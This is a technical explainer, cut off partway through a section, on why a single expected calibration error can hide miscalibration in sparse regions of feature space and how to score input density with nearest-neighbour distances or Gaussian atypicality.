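# Measuring calibration separately in sparse and dense regions of the data

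## Why one calibration figure can hide errors in sparse regions

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as chest X-rays into healthy and diseased. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which give every class a probability for each input. The class with the highest probability is the model's answer, and that probability is its confidence. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct. The idea comes from forecasting and is older than machine learning. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) uses the example of a calibrated weather forecaster, for whom it rains on 60%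 of the days given a 60% chance of rain.

The simplest measure of a departure from calibration is the signed gap, which is the mean confidence in a group of inputs minus the accuracy in that group. A positive gap means the model is overconfident there, a negative one that it is underconfident. The usual summary for a whole test set is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the absolute gap in each bin, and averages these gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the inputs:

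$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the $m$-th of $M$ bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of inputs in it, $n$ is the size of the test set, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence in the bin. Suppose a model's 100 predictions fall into two bins.

| Bin | Inputs | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap | Contribution to ECE |
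|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 40 | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 |
| Upper | 60 | 0.95 | 0.85 | +0.10 | 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.08, but the signed gap over all 100 predictions is only 0.04 (mean confidence 0.81, accuracy 0.77), because underconfidence in the lower bin offsets part of the overconfidence in the upper one. ECE avoids this offsetting between bins by taking the absolute value of each bin's gap. Within a bin, however, it averages before taking the absolute value, so differences between inputs with the same confidence are lost.

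### Dense and sparse regions

Inputs can differ in how familiar they are to a neural network. The network processes an image in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The last list before the output scores is the network's description of the image, and the space of all such lists is the feature space. Images that the network represents similarly lie close together in this space. In a network trained on photographs of animals, a golden retriever standing on a lawn lies in a dense region, among hundreds of similar training images. A dog in a raincoat, photographed from above, still has a correct label, but it lies in a sparse region with few neighbours.

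Sparseness and low confidence are separate properties. In *Beyond Confidence*, Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023) sort predictions by both. A picture that could equally well be a hog or a comic book is typical of the training data, but it gets low confidence because two answers fit. A toy hog resembles nothing in the training data, yet it can get high confidence. Because ECE groups inputs only by confidence, it can put the toy hog in the same group as an ordinary retriever that also gets high confidence.

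### Two errors that cancel

*Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (Xiong, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives a clear example. A model assigns every input a confidence of 0.7. Half of the inputs lie in a sparse region, where the model is right 50% of the time, and half lie in a dense region, where it is right 90% of the time. All the predictions fall into one bin, whose accuracy is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7. This equals the confidence, so the ECE is 0, even though the signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) is +0.2 in the sparse region and −0.2 in the dense region.

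The sparse and dense groups don't have to be the same size for their errors to cancel. If the sparse group were a tenth of the inputs, with the same gap of +0.2, underconfidence of about 0.022 in the other nine tenths would bring the total to zero, and few people would notice or care about a gap that small. Errors in a small group can also be hidden without any cancellation. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease-risk model that is calibrated over the general population but miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to move the average. If predictions are overconfident by 0.2 on 5% of inputs and perfectly calibrated on the rest, ECE is at most 0.01.

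The errors cancel only if the two groups share a confidence bin. Had the sparse inputs received a confidence of 0.7 and the dense ones 0.8, with a bin for each, ECE would have included both gaps. Reporting the direction of the error is good practice, but it does not prevent this cancellation. *V-ECE* (2026), a paper on estimating calibration errors, splits the error of a two-class model into an overconfident and an underconfident part. Both parts still compare confidence with accuracy among inputs of equal confidence, so both are zero in the two-group example.

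Gopalan and Hu point out that a predictor which always gives the average outcome is perfectly calibrated. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day makes no false statement, but the forecast is not very informative. Similarly, the model in the example can report 0.7 for every input and be right on average, but the 0.7 is not a reliable basis for deciding what to do with one particular input.

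Several studies have found this pattern outside toy examples, though their evidence bears on density to varying degrees. Xiong and colleagues show it directly for the image classifier XCiT on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The classifier tended to be overconfident on the tenth of test images with the most distant neighbours and underconfident on the tenth with the closest neighbours, while the diagram for all images together looked well calibrated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, find regions of opposite error in the answers of twelve language models on four benchmarks, although some pairings of model and benchmark showed mostly one uniform bias. They located the regions by learning where the errors gather, not by measuring density, so their result supports the general mechanism more than the specific role of sparseness.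 (In their paper, a positive error means underconfidence, the reverse of the convention here.) Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026), in *FALCON-Discover*, studied wrong answers given with confidence of at least 0.90 on seven two-class tabular datasets. These errors were concentrated in a small, findable part of the input space on some datasets but not on others. Weak support from nearby training data was only one of several signals used in the search.

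### What happens to a user who defers

A common use of confidence is to let the model answer when confidence is high and call a person when it is low. Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic network that passes control to doctors. Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and a human review, which is always right, carries a loss of 0.4. Accepting the model's answer is then better whenever its chance of being wrong is below 0.4, so the user sets the confidence threshold at 0.6. In the two-group example, every input has confidence above 0.6, so the model answers everything and the average loss is 0.3, as its confidence implied. But the model is wrong on half of the sparse inputs, so those should have gone to the reviewer. A user who could tell the regions apart would accept the model's answers in the dense half, at an average loss of 0.1, and send the sparse half for review, at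 a loss of 0.4, for an overall average of 0.25.

The opposite error occurs when the review cost is low. At a review cost of 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.8, so every input goes to review, and reviewers spend half their time checking answers that are 90% accurate. The average cost is 0.2, compared with 0.15 for a user who knew the region of each input.

Gopalan and Hu show that applying the ordinary threshold to a calibrated score is the best possible policy for someone who decides using only that score. The loss in both cases comes from information that the score has averaged away, not from bad reasoning by the user.

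Experiments on deferral show the same kind of harm in groups that are not defined by density. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested classifiers that abstain below a confidence threshold on five datasets of images and text. Average accuracy rose with abstention on all five. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, abstaining on half of the inputs raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. On CelebA, where the model labelled photographs of faces by hair colour, accuracy in the worst group fell as the threshold rose, because the model was more likely to be wrong there when it was more confident.

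The clinical evidence supports only the narrow finding that a low average ECE did not guarantee useful deferral. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that predict 25 conditions from intensive-care records and chest X-rays. One of them, MedFuse, had an average ECE of about 2%. Its AUROC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients with a condition above patients without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.739 when it made a prediction for every case and 0.705 when summarised over a range of deferral thresholds. Deferral should have raised the AUROC, though the size of the drop is uncertain because the reported spread around 0.705 is 0.136. Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the drop to miscalibration on the rarer conditions, but they compute per-class errors among patients who share a true diagnosis,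 and even a perfectly calibrated model can look badly wrong when errors are computed that way.

### Why one temperature cannot repair it

Recalibration means adjusting a trained model's confidences with held-out data, that is, labelled examples kept out of training. The most popular method, according to Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, is temperature scaling. A network computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class before it turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number $T$, the temperature, so that the new confidence is

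$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

One fits $T$ by choosing the value that makes the true labels of the held-out data most probable. The order of the classes stays the same, so the model's accuracy does too. Guo and colleagues used this small adjustment to reduce the ECE of one 2017-era image network from 16.53% to 1.26%.

Temperature scaling cannot correct both groups if sparse inputs need less confidence and dense inputs need more. Mattei and Loureiro prove that raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even, and so lowers the top one, for every input except an exact tie between all classes, which stays a tie. Any change of $T$ therefore helps one group at the other's expense. In the two-group example with two classes, the fitted temperature is exactly 1, which changes nothing, because the confidence of 0.7 already matches the overall accuracy. Lowering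 the confidence to 0.5 would correct the sparse half but leave the dense half underconfident by 0.4.

Temperature scaling can make errors in sparse and dense regions cancel out. Suppose a model gives every prediction a confidence of 0.9 but is right 60% of the time in the sparse half of the data and 80% in the dense half. It is overconfident in both halves, and its ECE is 0.2. Fitting a temperature lowers every confidence to 0.7, the overall accuracy, and ECE falls to 0. The sparse half is still overconfident, by 0.1 instead of 0.3, and the dense half has gone from overconfident by 0.1 to underconfident by 0.1, but ECE no longer shows either error. A low ECE after recalibration is therefore weak evidence that the model is well calibrated on sparse inputs.

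### Sparse is not the same as out-of-distribution

The terms "sparse region" and "out of distribution" overlap but differ in meaning. An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the training data, such as an aeroplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an outlier may come from the same source as the training data but sit in a low-density part of the distribution.

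Such ordinary but rare examples may well be numerous. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) models each class as a mixture of subpopulations, a few common and very many rare. In a training set of $n$ examples, some subpopulations appear once and others never, but those with a frequency of around $1/n$ can together make up a substantial share of the data. For example, if 1,000 kinds of dog photograph each make up one ten-thousandth of all dog photographs, together they make up a tenth of the total. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, call it informally known that natural image data have this long tail. This is more a plausible assumption than a measurement, but it is enough to show that a test set drawn from the same source as the training data can contain many examples from sparse regions.

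The mismatch also occurs in the other direction, when inputs from outside the distribution land in a dense region. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, and the features of the two overlapped heavily. A standard detector based on distance in feature space separated the dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

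If an input belongs to a class that was absent from the training data, every answer the model can give is wrong, so any confidence is overconfidence. Including such inputs in the sparse part of a test set would inflate the gap between confidence and accuracy there, without showing how well calibrated the model is on rare members of the classes it was trained on.

### The questions a measurement has to answer

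Measuring calibration by density requires a score for how typical an input is, which depends on the space in which inputs are compared and the examples they are compared with. It also requires a way to divide the test set and a measure of error to compute in each part. Xiong and colleagues propose a version of ECE that groups inputs by density as well as confidence. A difference between the parts may be no larger than chance would produce in samples of that size. Even if it is larger, density may not explain it, because sparse inputs may tend to come from rare classes or be hard for any model. Inputs of equal density could also err in opposite directions, so their errors could cancel within a single part, as they can across the whole test set.

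After describing the method, the report covers results from image and text classifiers, including Xiong and colleagues' study of 504 image models. It then discusses whether the pattern also appears in language models, numerical predictions, and methods that return a set of candidate answers. It also covers whether a correction based on density can close the gap, and what data should be used to check it. The final topic is how far a result from one model and one test set can justify trusting or distrusting the model's confidence on the next unusual input.

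## Measuring how typical an input is

The two-group example assumed that the sparse inputs were already known. Real test sets don't come with these labels, so each input needs a score computed from its position among other data. The score depends on three choices: the space in which distances are measured, the reference set (the examples searched for neighbours), and the formula that turns distances into a number. Changing any of these can move an input from the sparse part of the test set to the dense part, so a claim that a model is overconfident in sparse regions means little unless the reader knows all three.

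### Which space

Distance between raw images is a poor measure of how similar they are. Shifting a photograph of a dog by a few pixels changes many of its pixel values, while photographs of a fox and a hare on the same snowfield may have mostly the same values. Researchers therefore usually measure distance in feature space. Xiong and colleagues and Yuksekgonul and colleagues both take features from the penultimate layer, the last one before the output scores. For text classifiers of the BERT family, Yuksekgonul and colleagues use the final-layer vector of a special marker that represents the whole text.

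Some evidence that learned features help comes from outside classification. *GeoQ* (Nguyen, Serino and colleagues, 2026) estimates the errors of neural networks that imitate physical simulations, partly from the errors at neighbouring data points. On the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, looking for neighbours among the network's internal features instead of the raw inputs raised the correlation between estimated and true error from 0.41 to 0.49. This is a modest gain on a single problem, and *GeoQ* recommends raw inputs where physical distance already has a clear meaning.

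Density in a model's own feature space depends on the model as well as the data. One network may place a dog in a raincoat far from other images, while another that has learned to ignore clothing places it among ordinary dogs. Xiong and colleagues define proximity by the model's own features, so an image in a sparse region for one of their 504 models may not be in a sparse region for another. Comparing several models on the same unusual images requires taking the features from one fixed network.

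### From neighbour distance to density

There is a simple way to get from distances to density. Take $n$ reference examples drawn from a distribution with density $p$ in a space of $d$ dimensions, and let $r$ be the distance from an input $x$ to its $K$-th nearest reference example. A ball of radius $r$ around $x$ has volume $V r^d$, where $V$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 (about 3.14 in two dimensions, where the ball is a disc). If the density hardly changes inside the ball, a random example falls into it with probability of about $p(x) V r^d$. The share of reference examples that did fall into it is $K/n$. Equating the two gives the nearest-neighbour density estimate:

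$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{K}{n\,V\,r^{d}}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 reference examples in two dimensions and $K$ is 10. An input whose tenth-nearest neighbour is at distance 0.5 has an estimated density of 10 / (1,000 × 3.14 × 0.25), or 0.0127. If that neighbour is at distance 1, the estimate is 0.0032, a quarter as much. In $d$ dimensions, doubling the distance divides the estimate by $2^d$, which is 4 in two dimensions, 1,024 in ten, and about $10^{30}$ in a hundred.

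Xiong and colleagues skip the conversion to density. They average the distances to the $K$ nearest neighbours and define proximity as

$$D(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{x_i \in \mathcal{N}_K(x)} \text{dist}(x, x_i)\right)$$

where $\mathcal{N}_K(x)$ is the set of those neighbours, dist is ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between feature vectors, and $K$ is 10. Proximity is 1 for an input that coincides with all its neighbours and approaches 0 as they recede.

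The average distance and the distance to the $K$-th neighbour usually put inputs in much the same order. If the density is constant inside the ball, the average distance is, on average, a fixed fraction of $r$, which is 0.7 for ten neighbours in two dimensions. The two measures can disagree where density changes quickly. For example, if an input has five near-identical images close to it and nothing else around, its tenth neighbour is far away, but the five close ones lower the average.

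### Why the exponential does not matter for equal-sized groups

The usual way to divide a test set is by quantiles, for example into tenths of equal size, which depends only on the order of the scores. The exponential of minus the distance always falls as the distance grows, so it only reverses the order. The tenth of inputs with the largest average distances is therefore exactly the tenth with the lowest proximity. The same holds for the density estimate. Four inputs illustrate how the scales differ without changing the division.

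| Neighbour distance | Proximity | Density relative to distance 1, two dimensions | Density relative to distance 1, ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1/4 | 1/1,024 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 1/16 | about 1/1,000,000 |

Splitting the table into two halves of equal size gives the same halves whichever column is used. This is convenient because nobody knows the right value of $d$ for a real feature space, and ranking doesn't require it.

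The scale does matter for bins of equal width. Halving the range of distances puts the cut at 2.25 and leaves only the last input on the far side, while halving the range of proximities puts it at about 0.31 and leaves two inputs on each side. The scale also matters for methods that treat proximity as a continuous quantity, as one of Xiong and colleagues' own corrections does. They chose the exponential because it brings distances into the range from 0 to 1, and also to make the method less sensitive to the scale of the distances. The proximities still depend on the units, though. Multiplying every feature by 10 turns a proximity of 0.37 into 0.00005. Computers also often store numbers in single precision, which rounds the exponential to zero for any distance above about 104, so inputs beyond that distance can't be ranked against each other. For a split by quantiles, it is simpler to sort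 the distances themselves.

### Atypicality, a score from a fitted distribution

Yuksekgonul and colleagues work from an explicit model of the data. They assume that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud, that is, an ellipsoid that is densest at its centre. Each class $y$ has its own centre $\hat\mu_y$, and all classes share one covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, which describes the shape of the cloud. They fit both to the training data by maximum likelihood, and define atypicality as minus the largest log density that any class gives to the input:

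$$a(x) = -\max_{y}\, \log \hat{P}(x \mid y), \qquad \hat{P}(x \mid y) = N(x;\, \hat\mu_y, \hat\Sigma)$$

Here $x$ stands for the feature vector. Writing out the Gaussian density shows what the score measures:

$$a(x) = \min_{y}\, \tfrac{1}{2}\,(x-\hat\mu_y)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}(x-\hat\mu_y) + \text{constant}$$

The constant is the same for every class because the classes share a covariance matrix. So atypicality orders inputs by their distance to the nearest class centre, in units that count a step as long if it goes in a direction in which the features seldom vary. (The formula has no weights for the classes, so class frequency enters only through the fit.)

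The classes share one covariance matrix because the training data is limited. With 2,048 features, a covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries. Separate matrices for 1,000 classes would have 2.1 billion, far too many to estimate reliably from the training images.

The Gaussian assumption allows each class only one centre. Suppose a single class has one feature, with half its examples clustered tightly around −3 and half around +3. The fitted centre is 0, where there are no examples, yet an input at 0 gets the lowest possible atypicality. Its neighbour distance would be large, correctly indicating that it lies in a gap. The measures would disagree in the opposite direction for a small, tight group of dogs in raincoats, far from the average dog, which would have high atypicality but close neighbours. Neighbour distance is the safer choice where classes contain distinct subgroups.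 The Gaussian score is smoother, and computing it doesn't require storing reference examples.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues repeated their experiments using the average distance to the five nearest training examples and found the same broad pattern. For the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they split the test images into fifths by atypicality and computed ECE in each. In the most atypical fifth, ECE was 0.078 with the Gaussian score and 0.076 with neighbour distance. The two differed more in the middle fifth, at 0.041 and 0.029. Similar ECE values do not show whether the two scores put the same images in the most atypical fifth, which matters for claims about particular inputs.

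### Which reference set

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compare inputs with the training data. Xiong and colleagues look for neighbours in a held-out validation set because it is already at hand when one recalibrates a model. They note that the training set would also work. The two sets may give different answers, though, because a network responds differently to examples it has trained on than to new ones.

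Wang, Yu and Ming (2026), in *Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement*, show this in a simulation. They drew training, held-out and test sets of 2,000 examples each from one two-class distribution in 100 dimensions, trained a classifier, and measured the distance between the centres of the two classes. Among the raw inputs, the distance was 2.51 for the training data and 2.52 for the held-out data. Among the learned features, it was 3.66 for the training data and 2.98 for the held-out data, averaged over ten runs. Training had pushed the classes further apart for the examples it used than for new examples.

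This is indirect evidence about density. The distance between class centres is not a neighbour distance, and we can't infer the size of the effect in a large image network from a small simulation. The mechanism is plausible, though. Training moves the training examples away from the border between two classes, so a new input near the border will have other held-out inputs around it but fewer training examples. It will therefore tend to look sparser when measured against the training set than against held-out data. The model is also less certain about inputs near a border, so a score based on the training set may conflate being unlike the training data with being hard to classify.

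The choice of reference set also depends on what is being studied. Distance to training data measures how well the training examples cover the region around an input, so it is the more natural choice for testing whether a lack of training examples makes a model overconfident, despite the distortion. Distance to held-out data measures how common such inputs are in the population, as the network represents them, so it is better for testing how the model does on inputs that are rare in use. Neighbour distance needs no labels, so unlabelled inputs collected in use can also serve as the reference set.

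The size of the reference set also matters. Solving the density formula for $r$ shows that, at a fixed density and a fixed $K$, the distance to the $K$-th neighbour is proportional to $n^{-1/d}$. In ten dimensions, a reference set 50 times larger shortens distances by about a third, so a threshold such as "distance above 2 counts as sparse" cannot be carried over from one reference set to another. A small reference set also represents rare groups poorly. If one image in 10,000 shows a dog in a raincoat, a reference set of 25,000 holds two or three of them, so the ten nearest neighbours of another such image must include images of something else. A set of a million would hold about 100, and the same image could count as being in a dense region. Storage and search are rarely the obstacle to using a larger set. In Xiong and colleagues' timings with 25,000 reference images, the neighbour search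 took 0.04 milliseconds per image, compared with 5.6 for the network itself.

### An input is not its own neighbour

If the reference set contains the input itself, the input's nearest neighbour is itself, at distance zero. With $K = 1$, every such input would appear infinitely dense. With $K = 10$ and neighbours at a distance of about 2, the average distance falls from 2 to 1.8. This causes errors when only some test inputs belong to the reference set, because those inputs look denser merely from being counted as their own neighbours. It also causes errors when one sets a threshold on reference examples and then applies it to new inputs. If it affected every input alike, it would do little harm, because the order would hardly change.

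Nguyen and colleagues avoid the second error by leaving each calibration point out of its own set of neighbours. They take the 95th percentile of the resulting scores as the limit of the region in which they trust their error estimates. If they had kept the zero distances, the limit would have been too low, and too many new inputs would have fallen outside it. The comparison of sparse and dense images for XCiT, described earlier, needs the same care, because Xiong and colleagues looked for the neighbours of validation images among the validation images. Near-duplicates, such as two frames of one video, cause a milder form of the problem that leaving out the input itself does not fix.

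### How many neighbours, and which distance

A small $K$ makes the score noisy because the number of examples in a small ball varies by chance. The relative error of the density estimate is roughly $1/\sqrt{K}$, which is about a third for $K = 10$ and a seventh for $K = 50$. A large $K$ makes the ball so wide that the estimate averages over regions of different density.

Xiong and colleagues tested values of $K$ from 1 to 1,000 with ResNet-50. Calibration improved as $K$ rose from 1 but worsened beyond about 50, so they recommend 10 to 50. They measured how well their correction, which adjusts confidence according to proximity, performed, not how well proximity tracks density. The recommended range probably also depends on their reference set. It held 25,000 images from 1,000 classes, about 25 per class, so with $K = 50$ at least half of a typical image's neighbours must come from other classes.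 With a training set that has hundreds of images per class, larger values might do as well or better. The recommendation is a sensible starting point for reference sets of similar size, but it may not suit others.

Xiong and colleagues also compared Euclidean distance with cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two feature vectors, and with two faster methods that find neighbours approximately. The correction worked about equally well with each. They attribute this to the smoothness of the density they fit to the proximity values, which absorbs small measurement errors. Changing the method may therefore still move many inputs from one stratum to another, even if the correction works just as well.

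A few features with large values can also dominate Euclidean distance. The usual remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation in the reference set. The Gaussian score multiplies by $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$, which corrects for both differences in scale and correlation between features.

### Distances that are all alike

In spaces of many dimensions, distances between random points become nearly equal. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between points drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. In 300 dimensions, no pair lies closer than 20, and most lie about 25 apart. Two such points differ in each coordinate by an amount with variance 2, so the squared distance averages $2d$ in $d$ dimensions, which is 600 here, and its square root is 24.5. The standard deviation of the distance stays close to 1 however many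 dimensions there are, so it falls from about 42% of the mean distance in three dimensions to 4% in 300.

Every input still has a nearest neighbour, but a little noise is likely to change which example is nearest. Sorting the inputs by density will not reveal this problem, because there will always be a sparsest tenth, even if its inputs differ from the rest only by noise.

Real features are usually less extreme than this, because they do not vary independently. A network may output 2,048 numbers that vary along only a few dozen directions, and the effect depends on this smaller "intrinsic" dimension. The score may still be useful even when distances fall in a narrow range, because by the density formula, a 1% difference in distance corresponds to a 20,000-fold difference in density in 1,000 dimensions. Its usefulness depends on whether the inputs stay in the same order when the reference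 examples are replaced with others from the same source, which is easy to test.

### Hubs

Neighbour relations in many dimensions are also lopsided. Count how often an example $x$ appears among the $k$ nearest neighbours of other examples:

$$O_k(x) = \#\{\,y \neq x : x \in \mathcal{N}_k(y)\,\}$$

This number, the k-occurrence, always averages exactly $k$, since each example has $k$ neighbours. Its distribution becomes more uneven as dimension increases. A few examples, the hubs, are among the neighbours of very many others, while many "antihubs" are not among the neighbours of any example. *GICDM* (2026), which proposes a remedy for the evaluation of image generators, credits the discovery to Radovanović and colleagues in 2010 and warns that hubs make the notion of a neighbourhood unreliable for many points.

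Hubs arise because some examples lie closer to the middle of the data than others, as *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) explains. If the inputs $q$ average to zero, the mean squared distance from them to a fixed example $y$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|q-y\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|q\|^2 + \|y\|^2$$

An example with a small $\|y\|$, close to the centre, is therefore closer to the average input than examples farther out are. In few dimensions this difference hardly matters, because every input has examples nearby. But when all distances are nearly equal, being slightly closer is enough to put an example on many inputs' lists of nearest neighbours.

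Researchers disagree about what causes hubs, or at least about what to emphasize. According to *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021), Radovanović and colleagues attribute them to high intrinsic dimension. *GICDM* compares a Gaussian cloud with points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere, where no point is more central than another, and finds that the hubs disappear on the sphere. High dimension alone is therefore not enough to produce hubs, and the data must also have a center. Cosine similarity may help because it in effect places all feature vectors on a sphere, but real features do not spread evenly over it.

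If the ten nearest neighbours of most inputs are the same few hubs, a density score based on the average distance to those neighbours measures how far an input lies from the centre of the data instead of how crowded its surroundings are. The scores also depend on a handful of reference examples, so they would shift together if a different sample left those examples out.

*Are we describing the same sound?* (2024), a study of words that describe piano performances, includes two measures of the problem. One is the skewness of the k-occurrences, which grows as the distribution develops a long right tail. The other, the Robin Hood index, is the share of all places on neighbour lists that would have to be reassigned for every example to appear equally often. Suppose 100 examples have ten neighbours each, which makes 1,000 places. If 20 of the examples appear 30 times each and the other 80 appear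 5 times each, then 400 places would have to be reassigned, and the index is 40%. *scikit-hubness* (2019) describes a software package that computes such measures and offers ways to reduce hubs. The reduction methods need care here, because one that rescales each distance by how far the two points lie from their own neighbours would remove the differences in density that are being measured.

### Feature collapse

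The failures so far concern distances within a given feature space, but the network may also have discarded what made an input unusual. A classifier of cats and dogs doesn't need to represent raincoats. If its layers drop that information, the dog in the raincoat gets the same features as ordinary dogs, and no distance computed from those features can distinguish them. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes the extreme case, in which a network maps inputs from inside and outside the training distribution to the same point in feature space. It argues that the training objective directly encourages this in the method it studies, which computes uncertainty from distances between learned features. The dogs that landed among the cats in Li and colleagues' experiment, mentioned earlier, are an example from an ordinary classifier.

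Collapse makes sparse inputs look dense. If the model is overconfident on them, some of that overconfidence is counted in the dense stratum, which shrinks the measured difference between the strata. A measurement may therefore show no difference between sparse and dense regions because it failed to identify the sparse inputs.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) tests for this kind of collapse by computing the feature density of ordinary test inputs and of inputs from a foreign source, then comparing the two histograms. If the foreign inputs had landed exactly on ordinary ones in feature space, they would have the same density, so histograms that do not overlap rule out such a collapse. In the paper's experiment, the histograms overlapped for a standard network and separated for one with a regularised feature space. An overlap does not prove collapse, since two different places in feature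 space can be equally dense. A clean separation rules out collapse only for the foreign inputs tested. It would not reveal that the network has merged rare dogs with common ones, which is the case that matters most for calibration within the distribution.

Researchers have tried to prevent collapse during training. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) distinguishes methods that tie distances between features to distances between inputs from methods that make the features retain more information about the input. SNGP, introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), is a well-known method of the first kind. The paper observes that an ordinary network's confidence reflects an input's distance from the boundaries between classes, not from the training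 data. To make the network "distance aware", SNGP uses an output layer whose uncertainty grows with distance in feature space, and earlier layers that roughly preserve distances between inputs.

The technique for preserving distances is spectral normalization, which limits how much a layer can stretch its input. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) proves that it bounds distances between features in terms of distances between inputs. The idea is easiest to see in a residual layer, which adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input. If $g$ changes by at most $\alpha$ times as much as its input does, with $\alpha$ below 1, the triangle inequality gives

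$$(1-\alpha)\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|(x+g(x))-(x'+g(x'))\| \;\le\; (1+\alpha)\,\|x-x'\|$$

The left-hand side rules out collapse, since two different inputs can never map to the same point, but the guarantee weakens with depth. Ten such layers could shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size with $\alpha = 0.5$, or to about a third with $\alpha = 0.1$.

None of this helps someone examining an existing model. The practical alternative is to look at other layers. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats collapse as an obstacle to estimating uncertainty from features. It describes a network as a chain of layers, each with its own intermediate representation of the input. An earlier layer may still contain information about the raincoat, but it will also contain more irrelevant information, such as lighting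 and position, so it isn't necessarily better.

### Checks to run before using a score

Each choice is open to reasonable objections, so researchers should vary the choices and check whether the same inputs remain sparse. They can start by computing the rank correlation between two scores over the whole test set. This correlation can be high even when the scores rank the most extreme inputs differently, so researchers should also report how much of the sparsest fifth under one score is in the sparsest fifth under the other. Two unrelated scores would share about 20%.

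A good standard for judging the agreement between two layers is the agreement between two random halves of the reference set, with every test input scored against each half. If the halves agree on 85% of the sparsest fifth, then 80% agreement between layers is about as good as one could hope for, while 40% means that the choice of layer largely decides which inputs count as sparse. If the halves agree on little more than 20%, the score is mostly noise, and there is no point in computing calibration errors from it.

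The most useful comparisons are between values of $K$ (say 10, 20 and 50), between training and held-out reference sets, between the penultimate layer and one or two earlier ones, and between neighbour distance and the Gaussian score. It also helps to compute features for the same inputs with an independent encoder, a network trained differently from the model. Inputs in sparse regions of both feature spaces are probably unusual in themselves. Inputs in sparse regions of only the model's own space may still be the ones on which its confidence is unreliable, and a difference in calibration there can be real and useful, but it would be wrong to describe those inputs as rare in the world.

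Agreement is a limited test because two layers of one network can make the same mistakes, as can two encoders trained on similar photographs. It therefore helps to add some inputs that a person would call unusual but that belong to a known class, such as sketches or toys, and to check that they receive low proximity. Looking at the nearest neighbours of a few dozen inputs from each stratum takes an hour and often shows whether the network groups images by content or by background. The skewness of the k-occurrences shows whether a few hubs account for most of the entries in the neighbour lists.

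Computing these scores requires only the inputs and their features, so one can and should choose a score before looking at any calibration error. With several layers, reference sets and values of $K$ to choose from, some combination will show a large gap between sparse and dense regions by luck. If reasonable scores still differ on which inputs are sparse, one should report the calibration results under each score.

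## Splitting the test set and computing the error in each part

Once every test input has a density score, one can compare confidence with accuracy in sparse and dense regions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compute ECE separately for inputs of different atypicality, which gives the size of the error in each region. Xiong and colleagues propose PIECE, a single figure for the whole test set in which sparse and dense errors can't cancel each other out. They also propose a bias index, the difference in accuracy between dense and sparse inputs with the same confidence.

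In a made-up example that applies to all three, a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 500 of its 1,000 test inputs and 0.6 to the other 500. Half of each group is in a dense region and half in a sparse one.

| Confidence | Region | Inputs | Accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Dense | 250 | 0.94 | −0.04 |
| 0.9 | Sparse | 250 | 0.84 | +0.06 |
| 0.6 | Dense | 250 | 0.66 | −0.06 |
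| 0.6 | Sparse | 250 | 0.52 | +0.08 |

Ordinary ECE puts the 500 inputs with confidence 0.9 in one bin, where accuracy is 0.89, and the 500 with confidence 0.6 in another, where accuracy is 0.59. The gap in each bin is 0.01, so ECE is 0.01, and most people would call this model well calibrated.

### ECE and the signed gap in each stratum

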